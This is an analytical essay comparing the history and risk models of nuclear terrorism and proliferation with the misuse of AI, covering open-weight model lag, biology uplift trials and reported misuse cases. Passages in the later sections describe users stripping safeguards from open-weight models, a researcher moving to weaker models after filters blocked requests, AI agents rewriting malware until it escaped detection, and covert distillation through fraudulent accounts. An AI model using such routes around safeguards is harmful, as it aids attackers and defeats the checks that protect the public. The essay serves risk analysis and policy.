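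A decade without a nuclear terrorist attack does not prove a 20% forecast wrong, or even a 51% one. Allison (2018), in an article also called *Nuclear Terrorism*, says he bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that one would happen, and was happy to lose. He stands by his estimate, comparing the result to one toss of a slightly weighted coin, and gives the same odds, 51% or higher, for an attack by the end of 2024.

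That decade passed without an attack too. If the chance of an attack was 51% each decade, the probability of two decades without one was 0.49 × 0.49, or about 24%. If the chance was 1% a decade, as some skeptics thought, that probability was 98%. The actual record was therefore about four times as likely under the skeptics' estimate as under Allison's. That should shift opinion somewhat toward the skeptics, but it would not persuade someone who started out confident that Allison was right.

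### The material bottleneck

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing the uranium takes an enrichment plant, and producing plutonium takes a reactor and a plant to reprocess its fuel. These facilities are expensive and hard to hide. David Allison and Stephen Herzog note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) that the last steps in making a weapon can take place in small laboratories that outsiders are unlikely to notice. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have therefore concentrated on fissile material.

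A determined state can get past this bottleneck. Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea all did, although none of them was rich. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret program until 1991. About two dozen countries keep some ability to build a bomb as a hedge. Japan already owns enough plutonium for 1,300 weapons, by Graham Allison's figures, so scarce material can't be the reason it has no bomb. For a state, the bottleneck makes a bomb more expensive and gives other governments several years to notice and object.

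Terrorists face a much harder task than states because they cannot realistically build an enrichment plant. They have to steal fissile material, buy it, or get it from a willing government.

Herzog and his coauthor worry that AI will make secret nuclear programs easier by replacing scarce experts and helping to design equipment for producing nuclear material. Companies improve AI continuously for commercial reasons, while governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's program. The two researchers think detection still has the advantage, but their model of the race between detection and evasion is only illustrative, since they chose the starting scores themselves (50 for detection, 20 for evasion).

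### Why most capable states held back

Robichaud thinks most countries weighed the costs and benefits and decided against a bomb, for several reasons. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that gave up nuclear ambitions. Exporters restricted sales of sensitive equipment, and inspectors checked civilian plants. Countries that cheated risked sanctions or air strikes. He suspects that a norm against acquiring the weapons, which grew up around the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, may have mattered more than any of these.

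The treaty was weak at first. Robichaud compares it to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out. India's test in 1974 frightened the main nuclear exporters into agreeing on common export controls, and treaty membership roughly doubled to 91 countries by 1975.

The timing is some evidence that these policies worked. Seven states got the bomb in the 29 years to 1974, and only three more have done so in the 52 years since. But the countries with the strongest motives may have gone first, in which case the pace would have slowed anyway.

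Mueller gives policy much less credit. In his view, most countries never wanted nuclear weapons very much, because the weapons are hard to get, militarily useless and a waste of money and scientific talent. He thinks that efforts to stop their spread have made them more attractive to some regimes. Iraq's larger secret program after Israel's 1981 strike fits that claim. He also thinks that the wars and sanctions these efforts led to have killed far more people than all nuclear explosions.

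His account works well for Sweden, which chose not to build a bomb even though it had the ability and no formal ally to protect it. It works less well for Pakistan, whose former prime minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said that his people would eat grass or leaves to get one. It is also odd that so many governments keep the option open if the weapons bring so little advantage.

Motive and policy are hard to separate, because a security guarantee can remove a country's reason for wanting the bomb. Japan and Germany had little need for their own bombs partly because the United States had promised to defend them. Allison reported in 2018 that 60% of South Koreans wanted their country to have nuclear weapons, at a time when North Korea's new missiles were raising doubts about whether America would keep such promises.

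Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed. Herzog and his coauthor, like many others in this literature, distinguish willingness from opportunity and hold that a state needs both to obtain nuclear weapons. Opportunity stopped being the main limit for industrial countries decades ago, so whatever kept them unwilling must explain most of their restraint. Inspections and export controls probably did more to stop or slow countries such as Libya and Iraq, which were willing but needed foreign equipment.

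### What terrorists have tried

People have feared a smuggled nuclear bomb almost since the bomb was invented. In 1946 a senator asked Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, whether a few men could smuggle one into New York and destroy the city. Oppenheimer said they could. According to the Belfer Center's *80th Anniversary of the Trinity Test*, he added that the only instrument for finding it would be a screwdriver, to open every crate.

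Only two terrorist groups are known to have made a serious effort to get nuclear weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, trained scientists and contacts in Russia. It looked for nuclear weapons there, and in 1993 it bought a sheep station in Western Australia, partly in the hope of mining uranium. Al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s, according to a former member who testified in an American court, and Osama bin Laden met retired Pakistani nuclear scientists in August 2001. Allison says Abdel Aziz al-Masri headed al-Qaeda's nuclear program. Both groups tried the black market, but neither got nuclear material (Downes and Hobbs, 2017, *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*).

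People disagree about how much these efforts prove. Bunn and Wier (2005), in *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism*, call it a myth that terrorists have no particular interest in a nuclear catastrophe. Before 2001, many analysts believed that terrorists wanted a large audience but few deaths, and the attacks of September 11 cast serious doubt on that theory. Mueller replies that it is unclear whether any group really wants a nuclear weapon or only talks about one.

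In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) found no confirmed case of terrorists attacking a nuclear site or shipment with the clear aim of stealing a weapon or material. He writes that some research reactors with bomb-usable uranium had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence. Terrorists had overcome much stronger defenses elsewhere, so the lack of confirmed attempts is puzzling. Employees stole material in several cases, but none of the successful thefts seems to have been a terrorist group's idea.

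The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, keeps a database of lost, stolen and trafficked material. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) gives the latest totals:

| Incidents reported to the IAEA, 1993–2025 | |
|---|---|
| All incidents | 4,626 |
| Likely connected with trafficking or malicious use | 359 (8%) |
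| Intent unclear | 24% |
| Involving nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium | 14% |
| Most recent seizure of kilograms of material potentially usable in weapons | 1994 |

Most of the lost or stolen radioactive items were sources used in industry and medicine, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Seizures of potentially weapons-usable material have mostly involved grams, but a bomb needs kilograms. Most traffickers were opportunists looking for money.

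These figures are only partly reassuring, because they can't include thefts that nobody noticed, and governments decide what to report. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) gives a total of 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 the year before, but the rise came from late reports of older cases. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything.

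### Three estimates of a terrorist bomb

Several analysts have tried to calculate the risk of nuclear terrorism by breaking an attack into steps and multiplying the chances of success at each one. Their estimates differ enormously.

In *The Atomic Terrorist* (2008), Mueller lists twenty obstacles, such as getting the uranium, recruiting specialists and keeping the project secret. If a group has a 50% chance of overcoming each, its chance of overcoming all of them is (1/2)<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. Michael Levi, in *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), imagines only ten obstacles and gives the terrorists an 80% chance at each, which he considers generous. Their chance of overcoming all ten is then 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%.

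Bunn's model has fewer steps but treats each way of getting nuclear material separately. His numbers are illustrative, and he invites readers to substitute their own.

| Route to the material | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Share × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Gift or sale by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |
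| All routes | 100% | | 20% |

Bunn assumes that each attempt has a 20% chance of getting the material. A group that gets it has a 40% chance of turning it into a working weapon and a 70% chance of delivering and exploding that weapon, so each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 5.6%. Bunn also assumes two capable groups, each with a 30% chance of trying in any year. That makes six attempts a decade, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.056)<sup>6</sup>, or 29%.

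Mueller's and Levi's numbers describe one attempt, while Bunn's 29% covers ten years. Giving all three models six attempts makes them comparable:

| | One attempt succeeds | At least one of six succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller | 1 in 1,048,576 | About 1 in 175,000 |
| Bunn | 5.6% | 29% |
| Levi | 11% | 49% |

Published comparisons sometimes mix risks per attempt, per year and per decade. Downes and Hobbs say that estimates of the yearly risk run from one in three billion to more than one in two. The lower number is Mueller's estimate for a single attempt that must clear 20 obstacles, with a one-in-three chance at each (3<sup>20</sup> is about 3.5 billion). The higher number is Allison's estimate for a decade, which works out to about 7% a year.

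The number of attempts explains very little of the gap between Mueller's and Bunn's estimates. With Mueller's odds, terrorists would need to make more than 360,000 attempts in a decade to reach Bunn's 29% risk. The number of attempts matters more within Bunn's model. He knew of three to six attempts in the previous fifteen years, and if there were no others, the risk per decade falls to between about 11% and 21%.

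State help matters even less, at least in Bunn's model. If no government helped, his 29% estimate would drop to 28%, and if governments agreed to half of all requests, it would rise to about 40%. He and Mueller both think a state is very unlikely to hand over a weapon or the material for one. Mueller's reason is that others might trace the bomb and retaliate. Allison is more worried, because North Korea helped Syria build a reactor and faced few consequences. But Syria's government had a reputation and territory to protect, so the sale is weaker evidence about whether North Korea would supply terrorists. A finished weapon from a state would also let a group skip most of the obstacles Mueller describes, and Bunn's model does not fully account for that.

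Most of the gap between Bunn's and Mueller's estimates comes from the number of obstacles and the odds at each. Over twenty steps, Bunn's overall 5.6% would mean about an 87% chance of passing each one, compared with Mueller's 50%. Moving from 50% to 87% would probably feel like a moderate change of mind, but over twenty steps it multiplies the overall chance of success by more than 50,000.

Mueller's method also treats the obstacles as independent, which they probably aren't. A group that has already obtained uranium, recruited physicists and avoided the police is likely to be unusually good at the remaining steps. Suppose that 99 groups in 100 have a 50% chance of passing each obstacle, and the other has a 90% chance. The average chance of passing the first obstacle is just above 50%, but a randomly chosen group has about a 1 in 800 chance of passing all twenty. That is more than a thousand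 times Mueller's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the one exceptional group. Allison makes a similar point about the September 11 attacks, which owed much to the skill of a single planner, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed.

Downes and Hobbs object to all such models because terrorists adapt to defenses. When metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, for example, groups turned to hostage-taking and assassination. An analyst who enters a fixed probability for what terrorists will choose has therefore assumed the answer to the hardest part of the question. Downes and Hobbs also point out that Bunn's numbers for the black market are based on Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, both of which failed. They think the models are useful for finding where people disagree, but that the final percentages are misleading.

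Bunn shows that the percentages are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. His result falls from 29% to 8% when he halves both the chance of getting material by each route and the chance of making a weapon from it.

Allison argues in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* that the difference between a 1% and a 20% chance hardly matters when the consequences would be so terrible. That may be fair if we are only deciding whether to guard uranium, since the expense is small compared with the loss of a city. But a factor of twenty matters a great deal when we rank the risk of terrorism against the risk of war.

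Even by Bunn's estimate, nuclear terrorism causes fewer expected deaths than nuclear war. His model implies a risk of about 3.4% a year, which at 100,000 deaths per attack is 3,400 expected deaths a year. The forecasts of nuclear war by 2045 imply at least 5,000 a year by the superforecasters' median and 25,000 by the experts'. So the ranking does not depend on Mueller being right, although a somewhat deadlier terrorist attack could raise Bunn's figure above the superforecasters' minimum.

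### Material, intent or policy?

Bunn's model offers a rough test of why the risk of a nuclear terrorist attack has stayed low. If every group that wanted fissile material could get it, 28% of attempts would succeed and the risk of an attack over ten years would be 86%. If the material stayed as hard to get as it is now but ten times as many groups were trying, the risk would be 97%. Either change would make an attack likely, so the risk has stayed low both because the material is hard to get and because few groups are trying.

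But the two are connected. Bunn expects groups to try less often when they think they will fail, so the lack of intent is partly a result of the lack of material. Dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives, help separate these explanations because they need no fissile material. Lugar's experts gave a median 40% chance that one would affect a major part of a city within ten years. None did, although suitable sources go missing regularly. This suggests that few groups want to attack with radiation. The evidence is weak, however, because a dirty bomb would probably kill few people, and a group might reject it for that reason while still wanting a nuclear weapon.

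Good policy also helped. When the Soviet Union collapsed, it left about 22,000 short-range nuclear weapons spread over 14 of its 15 republics. US Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said in December 1991 that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their weapons, they could lose as many as 250. With American money and help, Russia collected the short-range weapons, and by 2018 nobody had found a loose one. The number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 52 in 1991 to 24 in 2016. Ukraine gave up the last of its material, enough for 15 bombs, by 2012, two years before Russia invaded Crimea.

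Counterterrorism may have helped as much as guarding nuclear material. Bunn considers a policy that removes a fifth of the capable groups and makes the rest 40% less likely to succeed. He says this would cut the risk of nuclear terrorism per decade from 29% to 9.4%, but he seems to have started from the yearly risk instead of the chance per attempt. His inputs give about 15%, so even this modest success would roughly halve the risk.

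Much of this policy worked only because the material was scarce. There was little of it outside a few hundred sites, so governments could count it, guard it and ship it out of a country. Scarcity probably also discouraged many groups from trying, and it therefore seems to be the main reason that terrorism ranks so low.

This makes the record on terrorism a poor guide to AI, unless AI depends on something just as hard to get. Robichaud suggests that computing power could be that thing, because training the largest models takes big clusters of computers that governments can find. Any reluctance terrorists have to kill on a huge scale would also limit their use of AI, but reluctance that came from expecting to fail would not.

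The restraint of states is a better precedent. Japan, Germany and Sweden could have built nuclear weapons and chose not to, so guarantees, inspections and norms can work even on governments that have the means. But most of those countries had little use for the weapons, and they could still have nuclear power.

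## Would misuse outrank war for a technology that spreads as AI does?

Terrorists have never had a nuclear weapon, largely because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion without either material, by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

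If nuclear bombs could have been made from glass, metal and batteries, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have tried to keep the discovery secret. But he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and before long any inventive science student could have worked it out. Banning the materials would not have helped much either, because they are everywhere. Some people would have blown up cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

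Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. They may be extremely rare, but if hundreds of millions of people can destroy a city and one in a million of them wants to, hundreds of cities are in danger.

In another of Bostrom's scenarios, only a few large states can build the weapons, but submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so whichever side attacks first survives almost unharmed. Leaders then need no unusual motives to start a war, because the fear of being hit first is enough. A motive found in only one in a million actors would be little cause for alarm among a handful of nuclear states. The risk of war therefore depends mostly on what a few leaders have reason to do, and much less than misuse does on how many people are able to do harm.

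A weapon that is harder to make can also be as dangerous as an easier one if each use kills more people. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. He thinks most cities might survive that, although groups like Aum Shinrikyo or al-Qaeda would become a much bigger threat. If the same five people could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, he expects someone would destroy civilization within a few years.

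Bostrom leaves open whether any real technology will be like this. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is moving towards easy nukes. He also warns against relying too heavily on stronger government, Bostrom's main remedy.

### When misuse would draw level with war

The formula for expected deaths can show how far a technology would have to spread before misuse killed as many people as war. For nuclear war, the median expert's 5% forecast for 2045 comes to about 24,000 expected deaths a year over the 21 years from 2024, if such a war kills 10 million people. For misuse, suppose that one able person in a million tries each year and that one attempt in ten succeeds. Misuse then matches war when

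able people × 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × deaths per success = 24,000

The numbers for misuse are invented, including the two death tolls in the table.

| | If a success kills 100,000 | If a success kills 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Able people at which misuse matches war | 2.4 million | 24,000 |
| Attempts at that point | 2.4 a year | One every 42 years |
| Successful attacks at that point | About one every 4 years | About one every 417 years |

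The world would notice misuse catching up with war if each successful attack killed 100,000 people, because there would be one every few years. If each killed 10 million, the world might not notice, because with 24,000 people able to carry out such an attack, the chance of going 81 years without a successful one would be about 82%.

These thresholds depend on the forecast for war. They use the survey's minimum of ten million deaths, so if a typical nuclear war would kill 100 million, it would take ten times as many able people for misuse to match it. Using the superforecasters' 1% instead of the experts' 5% would cut the original thresholds to a fifth.

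A technology that spreads can also make each attempt more likely to succeed. If AI raised the chance of passing each of Mueller's twenty obstacles from 50% to 80%, about one attempt in 87 would succeed instead of one in a million, which is about 12,000 times as many. If it helped with only ten of the obstacles, such as those that involve planning rather than handling materials, about 110 times as many attempts would succeed, or one in 9,500.

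As AI enables more people to carry out attacks, the average chance of success may fall, because people who can attack only with AI's help will probably be less skilled than those who could already attack without it.

### How fast AI spreads

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. Its spies helped, but Bostrom says it would have needed only another year or two without them. AI capabilities now spread in months.

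Whether obedient AI helps criminals depends on who controls it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can forbid attacks, and a perfectly obedient model would then refuse to help with them. But some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Whoever downloads such a model becomes its controller. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that users can remove the safeguards and that developers cannot recall downloaded copies.

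On tests of general ability, open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on December 3, 2026, and the best American one 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

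The lag is probably longer for some dangerous skills. AISI tested two leading open-weight models on cyber attacks and found them 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for models from most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a cyber lag of 6 to 7 months. Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. This may be because developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen.

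Even ten months is short compared with the time most states took to build a bomb. The change is even greater for small groups, because they can wait for someone to publish a model similar to those of the leading labs instead of repeating the labs' work.

The price of a given capability also falls quickly, though unevenly. On security tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28, about 98% less, for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later with similar overall results on those tests. In another pair, the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, only 60% less than the $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. These are list prices, so they partly reflect what each company chooses to charge.

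Labs can also copy a rival's model without stealing its parameters. In distillation, they collect many of a stronger model's answers and train their own model to imitate them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese labs of doing this covertly with its Claude models. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, made through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it has commercial reasons to object, but its safety concern is plausible. According to its own research, a model trained on a stronger one's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when few of those answers concern these subjects, and it does not inherit the stronger model's safeguards.

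### Are chips like uranium?

Robichaud suggests that computing chips might limit how many people can misuse AI, much as the difficulty of getting enriched uranium limits who can build nuclear weapons. The comparison works fairly well for training new models, because a terrorist group could neither afford nor hide the chips it would need.

But the group does not need to train a model if it can download one. A bomb uses up its uranium, but a model's parameters can be copied any number of times, so a single release can supply everyone. Control over training therefore prevents misuse only if everyone who can train a leading model also keeps it closed. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open releases in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

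Chips also become a weaker barrier over time. A bomb requires a physical minimum of uranium, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of AI with less computation. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, about five months after GPT-5, came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index of general ability with less than a tenth of the training computation. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and copying from stronger models may explain part of the saving, but the computation needed is clearly falling.

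Chips still limit how much AI someone can use. A criminal with a rented server can run a few copies of a model, while a government with a large data center can run many thousands. This gives states an advantage when an attack needs sustained effort, such as searching a whole country's software for flaws, but it matters much less when the attacker only needs good advice from a single copy.

### Claude Mythos Preview

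In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with such strong hacking ability that the company gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. AISI says Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023. Epoch AI was more cautious in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

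On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. So the selected organizations had about two months before the public could use a comparable model, and even then the public could not freely use its most dangerous abilities.

The safeguards seem to have held reasonably well so far. Anthropic's September misuse report describes many attacks that used its weaker models, but the company found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. The Chinese lab Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and eventually gave up. Still, Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, so its count probably leaves out the people best at hiding.

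The real deadline is when an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, that should happen between August and November 2026. AISI warned that its measurements could not predict this, because Mythos Preview was such a large jump. In October, Epoch AI rated the best open model, GLM-5.3, level with closed models from six or seven months earlier, so it is probably still slightly behind Mythos Preview, or at best equal to it.

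AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Nuclear history has no close equivalent, because a few months' warning would not have let cities make themselves bomb-proof. But the arrangement depended on one company's willingness to hold back a product it could have sold, and a company that publishes its model's parameters cannot offer the same head start. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a new American scheme for reviewing advanced models before release so far leaves out open ones.

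### Gas and anthrax

Chemical and biological weapons are a useful test of the claim that misuse overtakes war once a weapon becomes easier to make. They need no uranium, and much of the science has been public for decades. Yet states have still done most of the killing:

| | States | Small groups or individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | About 90,000 deaths from gas in the First World War | 13 deaths in Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 |
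| Biological | Thousands to several hundred thousand deaths from Japanese germ warfare in China before and during the Second World War | 5 deaths from the anthrax letters in the United States in 2001 |

The figures for states are estimates, and Japan's is especially uncertain because historians cannot easily tell deliberate outbreaks from natural ones. The table also omits the Holocaust, in which the Nazi government murdered far more people with gas than any army has killed with it in battle. That was a government's murder of people under its power, rather than war between states or terrorism.

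States had more than enough people and equipment. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat program employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic notes that most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science. The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in a war, but an accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people, about thirteen times as many as the anthrax letters killed.

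Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and its own chemical plant. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig and colleagues (2011) describe the group's years of failed attempts to make biological weapons before it turned to chemical ones. The group rushed to make the nerve agent for the subway attack because it expected a police raid, and it had only a crude way of spreading the agent. A competent army with the same agent could have killed many more people.

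The anthrax letters probably came from someone with much greater skill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, who died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A later National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack by an individual in recent American history depended on expertise that a state had paid for.

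This record also allows a rough check of the assumption that one able person in a million will try each year. If a million people have had the training to make a nerve agent since 1995, that rate would have produced about 30 serious attempts to kill on a large scale. The public record has far fewer, so the true rate among trained chemists may well be lower.

The comparison is a limited guide to AI. Trained chemists have spent years in universities and have careers to lose, so they may be less likely than other people to attempt mass murder. They are also easier to investigate, because there are few of them. After the anthrax letters, the FBI could concentrate on the few laboratories that worked with the disease. If AI let almost anyone do the same work, the people capable of it would be less like trained chemists and much harder to find.

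### Can AI supply the missing skill?

If a lack of skill held small groups back, AI could remove that barrier by giving them an expert adviser. The best direct evidence on whether it does is a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet, or the internet alone. Over eight weeks in 2025, they worked individually on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus.

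Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

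People disagree about why AI helped so little. Many would say that laboratory work takes a feel for the equipment that nobody can learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. On one task, the original analysis implied that 56 people with AI had chosen the right materials and only 12 of them (21%) had succeeded. But only 29 had used the right materials and method, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%.

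According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial's result may therefore reflect the limits of mid-2025 models more than a permanent barrier. But nobody has repeated the trial with newer models, and the people who chose the wrong materials might have failed at the lab work even with the right ones.

AI helps novices much more with work they can do on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a small study of 57 novices, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had ample time. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that people were not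 yet using them well. About 90% of participants said that safeguards gave them little trouble when they looked for sensitive information.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also distinguishes computer work from laboratory work. AI seems to make some of Mueller's obstacles much easier to overcome and others only slightly easier. Its effect would then be closer to the 110-fold improvement in the earlier example than to the 12,000-fold one, and perhaps well below both.

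Some biologists think the remaining barrier is weak. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not count on inexperience to stop an attacker. This is a good reason for caution, but Aum's failures show that a group with more than basic skills can still fail for years.

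Forecasters expect a moderate effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they said the chance of a human-caused outbreak would about double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. This would make sense if novices accounted for a quarter of the present risk, since 75% + 5 × 25% = 200%. The other three-quarters, from experts, governments and laboratory accidents, would stay the same. Forecasters may also have had other reasons, such as expecting governments to tighten their controls after such a trial.

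AI already does much of the work in hacking. AISI built a simulated company network and measured how many of the 32 steps in an attack a model could complete without help. It thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into the network and take it over. The open model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, the best closed model of seven months earlier. The simulation had no human defenders and set off no alarms, so a real company should be harder to attack.

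Hacking matters less than biology in a ranking by deaths, however. Most criminal hackers steal data or demand money. They could kill people by shutting down hospitals or power, but it is hard to see how one such attack could kill 10 million people. A contagious disease might, because it spreads without further help from the attacker.

### Misuse so far

Anthropic's report has the most detailed public record of AI misuse, covering cases the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Hackers linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data from about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another group of these hackers stole a company's access to AI and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks.

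States also appear prominently in the cases. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected the group's tools, AI agents rewrote them until the tools escaped detection. Six other cases involved conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. One Chinese researcher built software for choosing which air defenses to attack first, and changed its example targets to sites in Taiwan.

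The Yemen case is harder to classify. A group in the country's north used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets, and had plans for a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometers. It test-fired one guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. A few years ago, the group would probably have needed a state's engineers for this work.

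The five biology cases involved working scientists, mostly with state support or at state-linked institutions, whose research could serve medicine or weapons. None of the cases looks like terrorism, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. One researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked the most dangerous requests on its stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones, which the company thinks gave only limited help.

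The most worrying biological work in Anthropic's cases came from institutions rather than lone attackers, which fits the history of gas and anthrax. But the evidence is limited. Anthropic chose cases because they were notable or new, and one of its searches looked only at state institutions. Someone who planned an attack at home with an open model would not appear in its records.

### What defenders gain

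Defenders can use the same AI as attackers. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies in the same article that this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. The Russian group's self-repairing tools support Papadatos's point. Defenders used to gain some time by learning to recognize an attacker's software, and with AI they gain much less.

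Papadatos's objection is mostly about speed, and it is stronger for biology than for software. A company can write a fix for a software flaw and distribute it worldwide in a day, even if some customers take months to install it. A vaccine takes much longer to test, manufacture and give to billions of people, and AI can speed up only part of that.

Defenders, however, need to strengthen only a few obstacles, because an attacker has to pass all of them. Suppose that AI has raised the chance of passing each of Mueller's twenty obstacles to 80%, so that one attempt in 87 succeeds. If defenders then cut the chance at just five of them to 20%, only about one attempt in 89,000 succeeds. Biology has some obvious obstacles to strengthen. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for everyone, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it. An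 attacker with an excellent AI adviser would still need the DNA, much as terrorists with a bomb design still need uranium.

If controls like these worked, they would reduce the danger from small groups but hardly change the danger from states, which can make DNA in their own laboratories.

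## Would competition over obedient AI carry the same danger of war?

The danger from states with obedient AI depends mainly on whether it gives them new reasons to fight. Fear and secrecy drove the nuclear arms race, and both are already present in the competition over AI. It is less clear how much a state could gain by attacking first.

Obedience would not remove these causes, and it might make rivals more afraid of each other. Two governments that worry about losing control of their AI share a reason to slow down. If every system does what its controller wants, that reason disappears, and they have only each other to worry about. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, models the race as a set of games. In a game that the two sides play only once, they end up sabotaging each other. Cooperation becomes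 possible when Root adds dangers that threaten everyone. Obedience would remove one of these dangers, AI that does not do what people want, but would leave others, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.

### Fear and secrecy

Governments describe AI as a race they must not lose. The Trump administration wrote in its National Security Strategy that AI "will decide the future", and China promises in its latest five-year plan to take "extraordinary measures" to lead the field. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) compares this race with the nuclear balance. China can deter an American attack with about 16% as many warheads as the United States has (not counting retired ones), because extra warheads add little once a country can destroy its enemy's cities. The essay argues that no leader would accept having only 16% of a rival's AI capability.

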